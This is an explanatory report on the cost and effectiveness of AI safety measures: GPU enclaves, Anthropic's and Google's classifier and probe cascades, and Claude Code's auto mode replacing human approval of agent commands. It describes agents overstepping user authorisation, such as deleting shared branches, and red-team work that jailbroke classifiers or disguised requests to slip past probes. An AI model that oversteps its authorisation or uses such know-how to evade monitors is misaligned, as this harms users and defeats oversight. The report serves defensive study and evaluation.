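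NVIDIA's 2026 test ran under much better conditions. Its engineers kept a single model, the 397-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5, loaded on Blackwell Ultra GPUs and sent it 4 to 256 requests at once. They also used serving software with new patches for enclaves, including one that stops the GPU from waiting while results go back to the processor. Throughput fell by 2.0 to 7.5% with prompts of about 1,000 tokens and by 1.0 to 3.6% with prompts of about 8,000. NVIDIA promises 98% of normal performance in its subtitle, but the 14 results in its table average about 96%.

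The three tests are therefore compatible. They differed in how often data crossed between the processor and the GPU, how much arithmetic took place between crossings, and how well the software suited an enclave. A customer who rents a standard machine may see a result somewhere in between. In *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026) tested two models for Mozilla's Anonym on an H100 rented from Google Cloud and found that the enclave reduced throughput by about 10 to 17%. The larger model also reached its limit at 32 simultaneous requests, compared with about 40 without the enclave. The researchers suggest reserving 15 to 25% more capacity as a first guess.

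Software can also make swapping faster. Yin and Wang cut the time to load a 120-billion-parameter model into an enclave from 287 seconds to 8.4. Some of that gain came from ordinary good practice, since loading with eight threads took 57 seconds before they made any changes specific to enclaves. Martínez Ibarra and colleagues' figures predate this work and would probably be better today.

The percentage loss is larger on faster chips. Yin and Wang found that a workload which lost about 10% on an RTX Pro 6000, a cheaper Blackwell GPU, lost about 26% on a B300. The B300 finished the arithmetic sooner, but the exchanges took just as long. Unlike most computing costs, this percentage will rise with each generation of hardware unless programmers keep reducing the number of exchanges or chip makers build a faster protected path.

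### Counting the extra GPUs

An operator can make up for lost throughput by adding GPUs. If the enclave reduces throughput by a fraction d, the same work needs

1 / (1 − d)

times as many. A loss of 7.5% therefore requires 8.1% more GPUs, and that is the enclave's overhead. The difference between loss and overhead is small here but grows quickly. A true loss of 45 to 70% would mean buying 1.8 to 3.3 times as many GPUs, while the model-swapping study's result, properly converted, means 1.45 to 1.7 times as many.

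| Test | Throughput lost | GPUs needed to replace 100 |
|---|---|---|
| H100, one model loaded, one request at a time (2024) | 0–6.9% | 100–107 |
| H100, three small models taking turns (2025) | 31–41% | 145–170 |
| H100 rented from Google Cloud, one model loaded (2026) | 10–17% | 112–121 |
| B300, one model loaded, default settings (2026) | 21% | 127 |
| The same B300 with one setting changed | 9% | 110 |
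| B300, one very large model, patched software (2026) | 1.0–7.5% | 101–108 |

On the B300, an operator who knows about one setting needs 110 GPUs for work that would otherwise take 127. Much of the cost of an enclave therefore depends on expertise, which a large AI developer has and a hospital renting its first GPU probably doesn't.

Suppose the GPU time for one task in the earlier invented example costs $1. An enclave would add 1 to 8 cents on NVIDIA's figures, and 45 to 70 cents with constant model swapping. The deployer's threshold of 40 cents falls between these ranges. However, that threshold was for a control that stopped 80% of all incidents, and an enclave stops only those in which somebody uses access to the machine to read or copy what is inside. Most deployers would have a far lower threshold for an enclave, unless customers refuse to buy without the protection.

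Enclaves also make a service harder to run. NVIDIA disables some of its performance measurement tools when an enclave is in use, because they could leak protected data. A company that can't read prompts also can't investigate misuse in the usual way. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a 2026 talk, Tetali, the head of OpenAI's Private Stack team, proposes that safety checks could run on protected data without routine access by staff. The talk lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the unsolved problems. A developer that adopted enclaves to protect its weights could still investigate misuse in the usual way if it let its safety staff read prompts, but then it couldn't promise users privacy from the developer.

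### Who uses enclaves for AI

Some phone features already run in enclaves, or something close to them, by default, so users don't have to ask for the protection. Apple launched Private Cloud Compute in 2024 to handle requests too demanding for the device, using servers with its own chips. In June 2026, Apple announced in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* that the service would also run on NVIDIA GPUs in Google's data centres. In *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*, Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026) list the components as Intel processors with confidential virtual machines, NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs, and Google's Titan security chip. Apple planned to phase in the full set of protections over a summer preview, and InfoQ (2026) notes that Apple's own servers keep running alongside.

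Google introduced a similar service for its Gemini models in November 2025. TechInformed's *Google launches Private AI Compute for cloud Gemini* names two early uses, Magic Cue suggestions on Pixel 10 phones and summaries in the Recorder app. According to Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025), the company uses AMD enclaves for the ordinary processors and runs the models on a "hardened" version of its own AI chips, called TPUs. Google describes the TPUs' protection as comparable to that of a typical enclave. The LessWrong essay *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* counts Meta as a third company with such a system in production.

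Apple and Google both sell phones, and processing data on the phone is the obvious private alternative to their cloud services. So they had good reason to pay for protection that would make the cloud acceptable for personal data. Apple built its first version of this protection on its own chips, so it didn't have to wait for NVIDIA's enclaves to become cheap.

An enclave is usually an option for business customers. Cohere, a Canadian AI company, began offering an encrypted version of its Model Vault service in September 2026. Cohere's *Security Model* sets the goal that neither the cloud provider nor Cohere itself can read prompts or answers while the model is running. Cohere also plans to publish the serving software so that auditors can check that it doesn't log or leak data. InfoQ reports that Google has previewed cheaper confidential machines, with RTX Pro 6000 GPUs, for customers who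 don't need an H100.

There is much less evidence that frontier developers use enclaves to protect their weights. Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs) says its paper with Anthropic concerns the security of weights as well as users' privacy, but the paper sets out design principles and doesn't announce a deployment. The LessWrong essay's claim that OpenAI and Anthropic are building private clouds is a guess. Google runs Gemini models on protected hardware, but its technical brief is about keeping user data private and doesn't present the system as a defence against model theft.

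Some customers want to run a model on their own premises, which gives AI labs a commercial reason to protect its weights. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* offers labs this kind of protected deployment. The company OPAQUE has proposed an open standard, the Weight Custody Manifest, that would tie a model's weights to approved hardware. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* that the public demonstration used synthetic evidence instead of attestations from real chips.

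### What the user still has to trust

An attestation gives no assurance about the parts of a system it doesn't cover. Biderman and colleagues ran their prototype on Microsoft's Azure, where some of the virtual machine's code was closed, so users still had to trust Microsoft. Yin and Wang found a similar gap on the B300, where a customer who rents several linked GPUs can check each GPU and the virtual machine, but not the operator's software that controls the links between the GPUs.

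Physical access is a more serious weakness. In 2025, university researchers showed that someone with hands-on access to a server could defeat some of the protections in Intel's and AMD's enclaves with equipment costing less than $1,000. GPU enclaves are also affected, because the prompts and the key to the weights pass through the CPU's enclave on their way to the GPU.

The vendors reply that they never promised to stop such attacks. NVIDIA's threat model explicitly excludes physical attacks and side channels, which are leaks through signals such as timing or power use. This is a fair description of the product, but it means that an enclave can't replace locks and guards. Google relies on both, and its brief lists the physical security of its data centres among the defences against insiders.

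Apple goes further and keeps a permanent, checkable ledger of all the Google hardware in its service, so that nobody can quietly add or swap a machine. For parts that could leak user data if compromised, it requires attestation to be based on hardware from at least two independent vendors. These measures need staff, audits and cooperation between companies, which throughput benchmarks don't measure.

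A cheap physical attack matters most when a developer installs its model on a customer's premises, because the customer's own staff can open the server. In a guarded data centre, an intruder would first have to get past the building's security. Enclaves may therefore be least effective on customers' premises, where model weights need them most.

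## How did screening a model's answers fall to about one per cent of computing cost?

An enclave does not affect a model's answers. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but people keep finding jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to answer anyway. As a second barrier, a developer can run a classifier, a model that sorts text into categories such as harmful and harmless, and block whatever it flags. A good classifier is usually a language model too, which makes it expensive to run. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) note in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that a monitor about as capable as the model it checks could double the cost of each answer.

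Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) introduced a system to block harmful content, mainly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic wrote a "constitution", a list of rules about which content to allow, which permits a recipe for mustard but not one for mustard gas. Claude used the rules to write many sample prompts and answers, and Anthropic trained two classifiers on them, one to check prompts and one to check answers. When a new kind of attack appears, the company can change the rules and generate new training data.

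Over two months, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours trying to break an early prototype. None found a universal jailbreak, which here meant a single method that would get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests and used too much computing to be practical. The version Anthropic announced in February 2025 used less computing. In a test with 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts, it reduced the success rate from 86% to 4.4%.

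The screening system still added 23.7% to computing costs, so a developer that spent $100 million on answering users would have needed about $24 million more for screening. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, which was not a statistically significant increase. When Anthropic opened the system to the public for a week, one participant found a universal jailbreak on one of the last two days.

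### From 100 to 3.5

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, January 2026) describes how Anthropic rebuilt the system in three steps. The table gives each version's computing cost relative to the first generation. A "high-risk vulnerability" is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

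| Version | Relative computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Production queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| First generation: separate checks on prompt and answer | 100 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| One classifier reads prompt and answer together | 150 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of a small and a larger classifier | 27.8 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe in place of the small classifier | 3.5 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

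The first step made screening 50% more expensive. An answer can look harmless on its own but harmful next to the question that produced it, and the first generation's answer classifier was not given the question. The team replaced both classifiers with a single "exchange classifier", which reads the prompt and then keeps checking the answer as the model writes it. This halved the rate at which testers found serious vulnerabilities. The cost rose because a version of Claude Haiku 3.5, one of Anthropic's small models, now read every answer, a job that an even smaller model had done before.

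To reduce the computing cost, the team built a cascade, in which a first check that uses little computing power reads every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a larger classifier. The first check can be oversensitive because the larger classifier reviews whatever it flags. If the first check wrongly flags a chemistry student's question, the larger classifier lets the exchange through without the student noticing.

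Suppose the larger classifier costs 1 unit per exchange. The small one costs about a third of that and reads everything, while the larger one reads only about 10% of exchanges. The average cost of an exchange is then

1/3 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.433

and the small classifier accounts for 0.333 / 0.433, or 77%, of it. This matches the share that Cunningham and colleagues report.

The cascade was responsible for less of the saving than the table suggests. Cost fell 5.4-fold between the second and third rows, but the team also moved to a newer model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and made its software more efficient, and the updated larger classifier was already three times cheaper by itself. That leaves a factor of about 1.8 for the cascade. (The round figures above predict 2.3.)

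After this step, even eliminating the larger classifier's computing cost would have cut the total by only 23%. The team therefore had to find a way to read everything with less computation.

### Why a probe costs almost nothing

As a language model processes a token, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, which the next layer uses. Normally the software discards them once the model has finished with them. A probe is a very small classifier that reads these numbers and estimates from them whether the exchange is harmful. The simplest kind is

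p = σ(w · ψ + b)

Here ψ is the list of activations for the current token, w is a list of learned weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight, sums the results and adds b. The function σ then turns the total into a probability.

Cunningham and colleagues work through an example with 46 layers and 4,096 activations in each. The probe does one multiplication and one addition for each activation, so it needs

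2 × 46 × 4,096 ≈ 377,000

operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, because it has to read the text from the beginning and build up its own activations. The probe is about 21,000 times cheaper because the guarded model has already done the reading, and somebody has already paid for it.

Training a probe to work in the middle of an answer took some care. The training labels say whether a whole exchange is harmful, but the probe has to decide at every token. Two conversations may begin with the same innocent paragraph, and only one of them may turn harmful later. Under ordinary training, the probe would learn to rate that paragraph 50% likely to be harmful. The team instead weighted each token's error by how strongly the probe suspected harm at that point:

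weight at token t = e^(z_t/τ) / (sum of the same term over all tokens)

where z_t is the probe's score before σ, averaged over 16 tokens, and τ sets how sharply the weighting favours high scores. A low score in an innocent opening therefore costs the probe almost nothing, even if the exchange later turns harmful. A high score anywhere in a harmless exchange costs it a lot, as it should, because in use a single alarm blocks the rest of the answer. Averaging stops one odd token from raising an alarm.

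The team tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from people who had tried to break earlier systems. It was better than the small classifier from the cascade and almost as good as the Haiku one, although it raised more false alarms on harmless scientific questions. The probe and the Haiku classifier also tended to make different mistakes, so using them together worked better than using either alone. In the final system, the probe reads everything and escalates about 5.5% of traffic to the Haiku classifier. The decision then depends on a combined score:

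0.55 × the probe's score + 0.45 × the classifier's score

The cost in the last row of the table follows almost exactly from the escalation rate. If the probe is free and the Haiku classifier reads 5.5% of exchanges, the average cost is 0.055 units instead of 0.433. That is a 7.9-fold reduction, and 27.8 divided by 7.9 is 3.5. Nearly all of the remaining cost comes from the Haiku classifier, so a probe that escalated half as many exchanges would roughly halve the total.

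The computing cost of screening fell 43-fold from the exchange classifier to the final system. Only about threefold of that came from a newer model and better software, and the rest came from changing which exchanges were screened in full. A general fall in the price of AI would not have lowered the classifier's percentage, because the guarded model would have become cheaper too.

### One per cent of what?

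If the first generation added 23.7% and the successor costs 3.5% as much, the successor should add

23.7% × 3.5% = 0.83%

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the extra cost at roughly 1%. The two figures agree only loosely because they refer to different models. Anthropic measured the 23.7% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and its 1% is for traffic to Claude Opus 4.0. The same classifier adds a smaller percentage to the cost of an expensive model than to that of a cheap one, so this system could add well over 1% to the cost of running a developer's smallest model.

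False alarms fell by much less than Anthropic reports if both systems are judged on production traffic. During December 2025, Anthropic ran the final system on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a "shadow deployment", which normally means recording a system's verdicts without acting on them. It flagged 0.05% of queries, or one in 2,000. Anthropic compares this with the 0.38 points from 2025 and reports an 87% drop, but the 2025 figure came from those 19 or so conversations. Cunningham and colleagues put the first generation at 0.073% of production queries, which makes the drop about a third. Both intermediate versions refused fewer queries than the final one.

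Suppose, using the invented figures from earlier sections, that a query costs $1 in GPU time and a false alarm costs $20. Suppose also that every refusal is a false alarm. With Anthropic's 2025 figures, screening costs 23.7 cents per query in computing and 7.6 cents in false alarms. With the successor, it costs 0.8 cents in computing and 1 cent in false alarms. Computing's share of the cost has fallen from three-quarters to less than half, so a developer that wants to reduce the total further has as much reason to improve accuracy as efficiency.

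### How much the tests prove

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and made about 198,000 attempts. They found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours of work, and no universal jailbreak. As in the earlier rounds, they looked for a method that would work on eight questions about weapons, and language models graded the answers for detail.

One success is not much to base a rate on. The first generation had 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts. If the new system were no better and attempts were independent, testers would have expected to find three or four, and would have found one or none about 12% of the time. The result favours the new system but doesn't rule out luck. It is even weaker evidence that adding the probe made the cascade more robust, since testers would have expected fewer than two at the earlier cascade's rate.

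The classifiers also guarded different models across the rounds (Claude Sonnet 3.7 in one, Opus 4 in two and Sonnet 4.5 in the last), and Anthropic changed the questions and the rewards along the way. Cunningham and colleagues argue that robustness depends mostly on the classifier, so the choice of guarded model should matter little. They also disclose that experts working outside the reward programme found universal jailbreaks for the earlier cascade, using automated tools and a lot of effort, after the programme's participants had found none. The same could happen to its successor. Still, the computing cost fell 29-fold from the first generation, and the tests give no sign that protection weakened as a result.

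### From Sonnet 4.5 to Fable

Anthropic built the final system for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the company rolled out its current filters early in 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5, published in June, says that all the company's recent frontier models have classifiers that block chemical and biological misuse, but doesn't specify which use probes.

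Fable 5 is the public version of Mythos 5, a model whose hacking skills led Anthropic to limit the unrestricted version to vetted partners. A probe screens all of Fable 5's traffic for harmful hacking requests and passes suspicious exchanges to a classifier, and the decision depends on both. Anthropic says it modelled this system on Constitutional Classifiers. Similar cascades now check AI agents' actions as well as their answers.

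A probe works only with the model whose activations it was trained on, while a separate classifier can be used with different models. When Anthropic tested similar safeguards on Claude Opus 4.8, it could reuse the classifier but had to train a new probe on the same data. Probes therefore add a little engineering work to every new release.

Applying the design to hacking also showed that screening can annoy users even when it takes little computing. Legitimate security work looks much like an attack, and Anthropic chose to block broadly so that it could release Fable 5 sooner. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes the company as saying that more than 95% of sessions involve no "fallback", in which a flagged request goes to the weaker Opus 4.8 instead, so up to one session in 20 may have involved one. This isn't comparable with one query in 2,000, since a session can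 contain many queries and Fable 5 has filters for several more subjects. But some fallbacks were plainly false alarms, such as the one Understanding AI's reporter triggered by asking "What is protein?"

A false alarm disrupts the user less if the request falls back to another model than if it is refused, because the user still gets an answer. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) reports fewer false alarms on hacking than Fable 5 had at launch. The safeguards were still more likely to trigger than those on Claude Opus 5, because Anthropic wanted a wider safety margin for a model with stronger hacking skills.

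Despite this margin, testers still got past the safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Fable 5's hacking safeguards before release and found a jailbreak that worked on single questions within a few hours. After about two more days, its testers could sometimes get the model through several steps of a malicious task, but not reliably through a whole one. The institute called the results interim and warned against using the times to compare Fable 5 with other models. Anthropic expects the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts and plans to update them whenever a universal jailbreak becomes public.

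### Google's probes for Gemini

Google reached a similar design separately. Kramár and colleagues trained probes to spot hacking requests in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of Google's cheaper models. Their results informed the probes Google now runs on public versions of Gemini. Unlike Anthropic's system, the probes in the study read only prompts, not the model's answers.

The researchers' main difficulty was long prompts. A simple probe averages its score over the whole prompt, so a harmful request buried in a large amount of ordinary code barely changes the average. These prompts were often close to a million tokens long, and the simple probe missed 99% of the attacks in them. Training on prompts that long would have helped, but it cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. The researchers instead designed a probe that averages the score over ten tokens at a time and keeps the highest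 average. They trained it only on short prompts, and it missed 3% of the attacks in long ones.

They then compared this probe with Gemini models prompted to do the same job. They scored each method by combining its misses and false alarms into one error rate, giving the most weight to false alarms on everyday prompts because nearly all real prompts are harmless.

| Method | Weighted error |
|---|---|
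| Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier | 2.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro as classifier | 2.2% |
| Best-tested new probe | 2.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as classifier | 3.7% |
| Simple averaging probe | 6.2% |

The new probe was more than 10,000 times cheaper than the language models. Google also tried a cascade slightly different from Anthropic's. The system lets a prompt through if the probe's score is very low, flags it immediately if the score is very high, and sends it to a language model only if the score is in between. The cascade had a lower error rate than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of error were wide and mostly overlapped.

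Google and Anthropic differ over how well probes resist attackers. Anthropic argues that probes are harder to fool than ordinary classifiers, because an attacker can shape what a model writes more easily than its activations. Kramár and colleagues at Google found that their methods did little to stop attackers who adapt to the defence. When they used a language model to disguise harmful requests, the new probe missed 42% of them and Flash missed 21%. The subject may explain part of the disagreement, since hacking requests are hard to tell from ordinary programming. Anthropic's probe also has the advantage of reading the answer, which may reveal a disguised request. But Google's result is a good reason to keep a full classifier behind the probe.

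OpenAI uses a cascade that doesn't start with a probe. Cunningham and colleagues describe its first stage as a fast classifier that checks only whether a conversation is about a sensitive subject such as biology. A more expensive model then judges the conversations the classifier flags.

### Running many monitors at once

A developer may want to watch for many things besides weapons, such as leaks of personal data or an agent that ignores its instructions. Researchers in 2026 have tried to make each extra monitor cheaper to run or more accurate.

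*Speculative Probing* (Zhang, Zhang and Shmatikov, 2026) also reuses existing work, this time from a small module included in many recent models. The module predicts the next few tokens so that the main model can check several at once and generate text faster. By the time an answer is finished, the module has processed all of it, so the method adds one to five learned inputs at the end and reads a verdict from the module's output. Each new task needs fewer than 20,000 trained parameters. The paper puts the extra computing at less than 1%, a figure calculated from the number of operations and not confirmed by timing.

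Speculative probing was tested on spotting unsafe prompts in several languages. It was right 76 to 78% of the time with the 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5, an open model. Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard, two safety classifiers with 8 billion parameters each, scored 67% and 75%. A type of probe from the Gemini study did about as well as speculative probing on the same data. But with a smaller Qwen model, that probe fell from 80.5% to 69% on an unfamiliar set of prompts, while speculative probing held at 79%. This accuracy is far too low for blocking users directly, since half the test prompts were unsafe and almost no real ones are, but it could be good enough for the first stage of a cascade.

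Even probes that each use very little compute add up when a developer runs a thousand of them. *GATEWATCH* (Spanioli and David, 2026) measured this on Gemma 2, an open Google model with 9 billion parameters, using one A100 GPU. A thousand small neural-network or feature-based probes that read every layer and every token cut throughput to 66–81% of normal. A thousand GateWatch monitors kept it at 97–98%, so an operator would need only 2–3% more GPUs.

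GateWatch saves this work by using very little of what the model computes. It relies on a sparse autoencoder, which translates activations into features that people can often name, such as "an offer" or "a personal address". Each monitor is a short logical rule over about four of these features. A rule for spam might flag a message that contains an offer and doesn't end with a person's name. Developers can read the rule and see why it raised an alarm, which they can't do with thousands of learned weights.

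GateWatch was less accurate than the best ordinary probes, averaging 80.5% across 24 tasks against their 83.8%. It did well where the presence of certain ideas in the text indicates the answer, as with spam, and worse where the answer depends on how two sentences relate. The thousand-monitor test included artificial monitors and measured only speed, so nobody yet knows how many false alarms a thousand real monitors would raise in total. If each wrongly flagged one harmless query in 2,000, independently of the others, about 39% of harmless queries would set off at least one monitor.

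### When a second model has to read the text

All these savings depend on access to the activations of the model that wrote the answer. In *When Do Model Internals Help?*, Guan, Chen and Pan (2026) compared probes on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with Qwen3Guard-Stream, a 4-billion-parameter classifier that reads the text as it appears. The classifier needed about 760,000 times as much extra computing as their best all-round probe. It caught 95% of harmful answers and raised false alarms on 5.8% of safe ones. The probe caught 91% and raised false alarms on 1.7%, but it usually flagged harmful answers later in the text.

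The probe loses that advantage if the activations are gone or came from a model it wasn't trained on. The model it was trained on then has to process the whole text to produce new activations. Guan and colleagues did this in a later experiment, running answers from smaller models through the 32-billion-parameter model so that its probe could score them. They don't separately report how much computing this took, but computing per token is roughly proportional to a model's size. Using the probe this way would therefore take about eight times as much computing as running the 4-billion-parameter classifier.

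The companies that run the models therefore get nearly all the benefit. Businesses that rent a closed model through an API, and outside auditors working from saved conversations, receive only text, not activations. To run their own check, they have to pay for a model to read everything or put a small text classifier at the front of a cascade. In Anthropic's system, using a text classifier at that stage would by itself raise the cost about eightfold.

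## Why did review of agents' actions pass from people to models?

A filter for dangerous answers doesn't stop an agent from deleting the wrong folder. Until 2026, the usual safeguard was to have the agent show a person a command and wait for approval before running it. By the end of September that year, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, was sending most of these decisions to a second model by default. OpenAI had a similar system for its agent, Codex.

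### The cost of a click

Approving commands by hand uses almost no computing, but it can cost more than the agent does. Anthropic's *Manage costs effectively* puts the average bill for Claude Code in large companies at about $13 per developer per active day. Suppose the developer's time costs $60 an hour and each prompt takes 30 seconds to read and answer. Each prompt then costs 50 cents, and 26 of them cost as much as the agent does for the day. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) refers to dozens or hundreds of such decisions a day. A hundred would take 50 minutes and cost $50, adding nearly 400% to the agent's bill. The agent would also sit idle whenever the developer was away.

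Many users stopped reviewing each action. Users approved 97% of permission prompts, and 25% of interactive sessions began with the prompts switched off. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, and that share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Many of these rules were broad enough to cover practically any command.

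OpenAI saw the same habits among its own staff. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes users who turn off the sandbox, write rules that are far too permissive, or approve commands they don't fully understand. A sizable minority had allowed every command beginning with "python", even though a Python program can do nearly anything.

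The 97% approval rate is weak evidence of fatigue, because nearly all commands are harmless and an attentive reviewer would approve nearly all of them too. OpenAI's automatic reviewer approves about 99%. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, which is better evidence of fatigue. They may reject a plan for reasons unrelated to safety, but they evidently read it first.

### How auto mode decides

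Anthropic's replacement for the prompts is called auto mode. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, describes what happens when the agent wants to act:

1. Tools that can't change anything, such as those for reading and searching files, run at once. So do commands covered by the user's own narrow rules. Auto mode suspends the very broad rules, because they would let the riskiest commands skip the check.
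2. Edits to files inside the project also go ahead, since the developer can inspect and undo them later.
3. Everything else, including shell commands and web requests, goes to a classifier, which in March was Claude Sonnet 4.6 with special instructions. It answers with a single token, yes or no, and its instructions tell it to block if in doubt.
4. If the answer is to block, the same model looks at the same material again, reasons step by step, and gives a final verdict.
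5. A blocked agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

This is a cascade, like the ones that screen answers, but both stages use the same model. It saves compute because the model writes one token for most actions and a paragraph of reasoning only for the flagged ones. The second stage can also reuse nearly all the processing from the first, because only the final instruction changes.

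The classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations so that the agent can't use them to persuade the classifier to make a bad decision. It also removes the results that tools return, because an attacker could plant instructions in them. (A separate probe scans those results before the agent reads them and adds a warning to anything suspicious.) Removing this text deprives the classifier of some useful context. If the agent tries to cancel a job that the user never named, for example, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up the job's number or made it up. Even so, restoring the text made the classifier worse at catching agents that overstepped.

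Anthropic tested the two stages on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents, 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data, and 52 real cases of "overeager" behaviour. An overeager agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised. One agent was vaguely asked to tidy up old branches (parallel versions of the code) and tried to delete the copies on a shared server.

| | Harmless actions wrongly blocked | Overeager actions missed | Artificial leaks missed |
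|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes 95% of the false alarms but more than doubles the misses. Without it, the product would be close to unusable, because at a false alarm rate of 8.5% a session would reach the limit of 20 blocks after about 235 harmless actions. With the second stage, the rate drops to 0.4% and a session would reach the limit after about 5,000.

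Whether the extra misses are acceptable depends on how much damage a miss can do. If one action in 10,000 is dangerous, then over 10,000 actions the second stage prevents about 810 false alarms and lets through an extra 0.104 dangerous actions, which is about 7,800 fewer false alarms for each additional miss. If each false alarm wastes 50 cents of somebody's time, that saves $3,900 per additional miss. The saving outweighs the loss of a developer's afternoon of work, but it is far smaller than the loss of a company's customer database. Anthropic still recommends that people check high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

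The 17% is also a rough figure, based on about nine misses out of 52, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. A user who asks an agent to clean up a proposed change has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried rewording the instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

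### How well people do the same job

A miss rate of 17% is much lower than the rate Anthropic measured for people. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research company. They knew they were in a coding study and were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, though nothing dangerous ever ran. Of the testers, 143, or 13.6%, refused it. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

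The testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed the same.

People also caught few of the commands that the classifier missed. Of the 116 commands that auto mode let through, people had blocked only six, so requiring both to approve would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%.

In the first section's invented example, a person's review and a small model's review were each worth 40 cents a task. With the study's figures, the person's review is worth about 7 cents and the model's about 44 cents. The person's review still costs $2, so by these figures it cost more than it was worth even before models became cheap, which may be why so many users had stopped reading the prompts.

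The gap may well be narrower in practice. The testers worked in an artificial environment and had no code of their own to lose. The commands were clearly dangerous, whereas real mistakes tend to look like sensible problem-solving, and auto mode missed more of those. Anthropic was also testing its own product, shortly before making it the default. Still, to match the classifier, developers would have to catch dangerous commands more than six times as often as the testers did. Someone who reads every command carefully may well manage that, and Anthropic grants that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for them.

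Data from real use support the same conclusion, but less strongly. Anthropic looked at sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users had chosen their own modes, perhaps for different kinds of work, and a model graded the sessions.

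Apollo Research, a British company that tests AI systems, spent two weeks attacking auto mode with artificial examples. Anthropic then gave the classifier more context, such as whether a code repository is public. The classifier's miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%, and it improved even on attacks that Apollo had kept secret.

### Who gets auto mode, and who pays for it

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced auto mode on 24 March as a preview for the Team plan. It reached the Pro plan in May, according to Anthropic's *Week 21 · May 18–22, 2026* (2026), and became generally available on 10 July. On 14 August it became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans.

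Business customers followed six weeks later. On 28 September, auto mode became the starting mode for sessions in the terminal and in VS Code, a popular code editor, according to Anthropic's changelog for Claude Code (2026). The change applied "on every plan and provider", including for customers who reach Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* still listed this default at the start of December. Users and administrators can choose another mode, and a default they have already set stays in place. In late October, Anthropic also began making auto mode the default in most of its other Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans.

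At first, customers paid for the classifier's tokens. Anthropic stopped charging most subscribers for them on 7 August, and did the same for Enterprise customers, direct users of its API and the cloud platforms on 19 September. In a few configurations, Claude Code can still fall back, with a warning, to a classifier that the customer pays for. Some sessions that withhold usage data from Anthropic lost this fallback on 6 November. If Anthropic's servers can't check an action, Claude Code asks the user or refuses.

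Anthropic probably absorbs the cost because interruptions were costing it more. Vorwerck (2026) reports in *Running auto mode in production* that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. Among Team and Enterprise customers who adopted auto mode, users completed about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to a shared codebase). Keen adopters may have been more productive anyway, but an agent that stops less often is easier to sell.

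Because Anthropic was paying for the checks, it also became easier to add more of them; customers billed for each check would have had reason to complain. Since 23 September, shell commands that only read data or run inside a sandbox also wait for the classifier when the check runs on Anthropic's servers.

Some customers objected to the new default for other reasons. Ganglani (2026) argues in *Claude Code 2.0 New Rules* that it quietly loosened the safety settings of teams that had never chosen a mode. This is correct for teams that read their prompts. In *Claude Code, Codex and Agentic Coding #7*, the blogger thezvi compares auto mode with what people were actually doing, which was often clicking yes without thinking, and finds it imperfect but much safer than skipping the checks. The two disagree mainly because they have different users in mind. Ganglani's complaint about consent applies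 to both kinds of user, since a supplier changed how much human oversight its customers had, and some of them may not have noticed.

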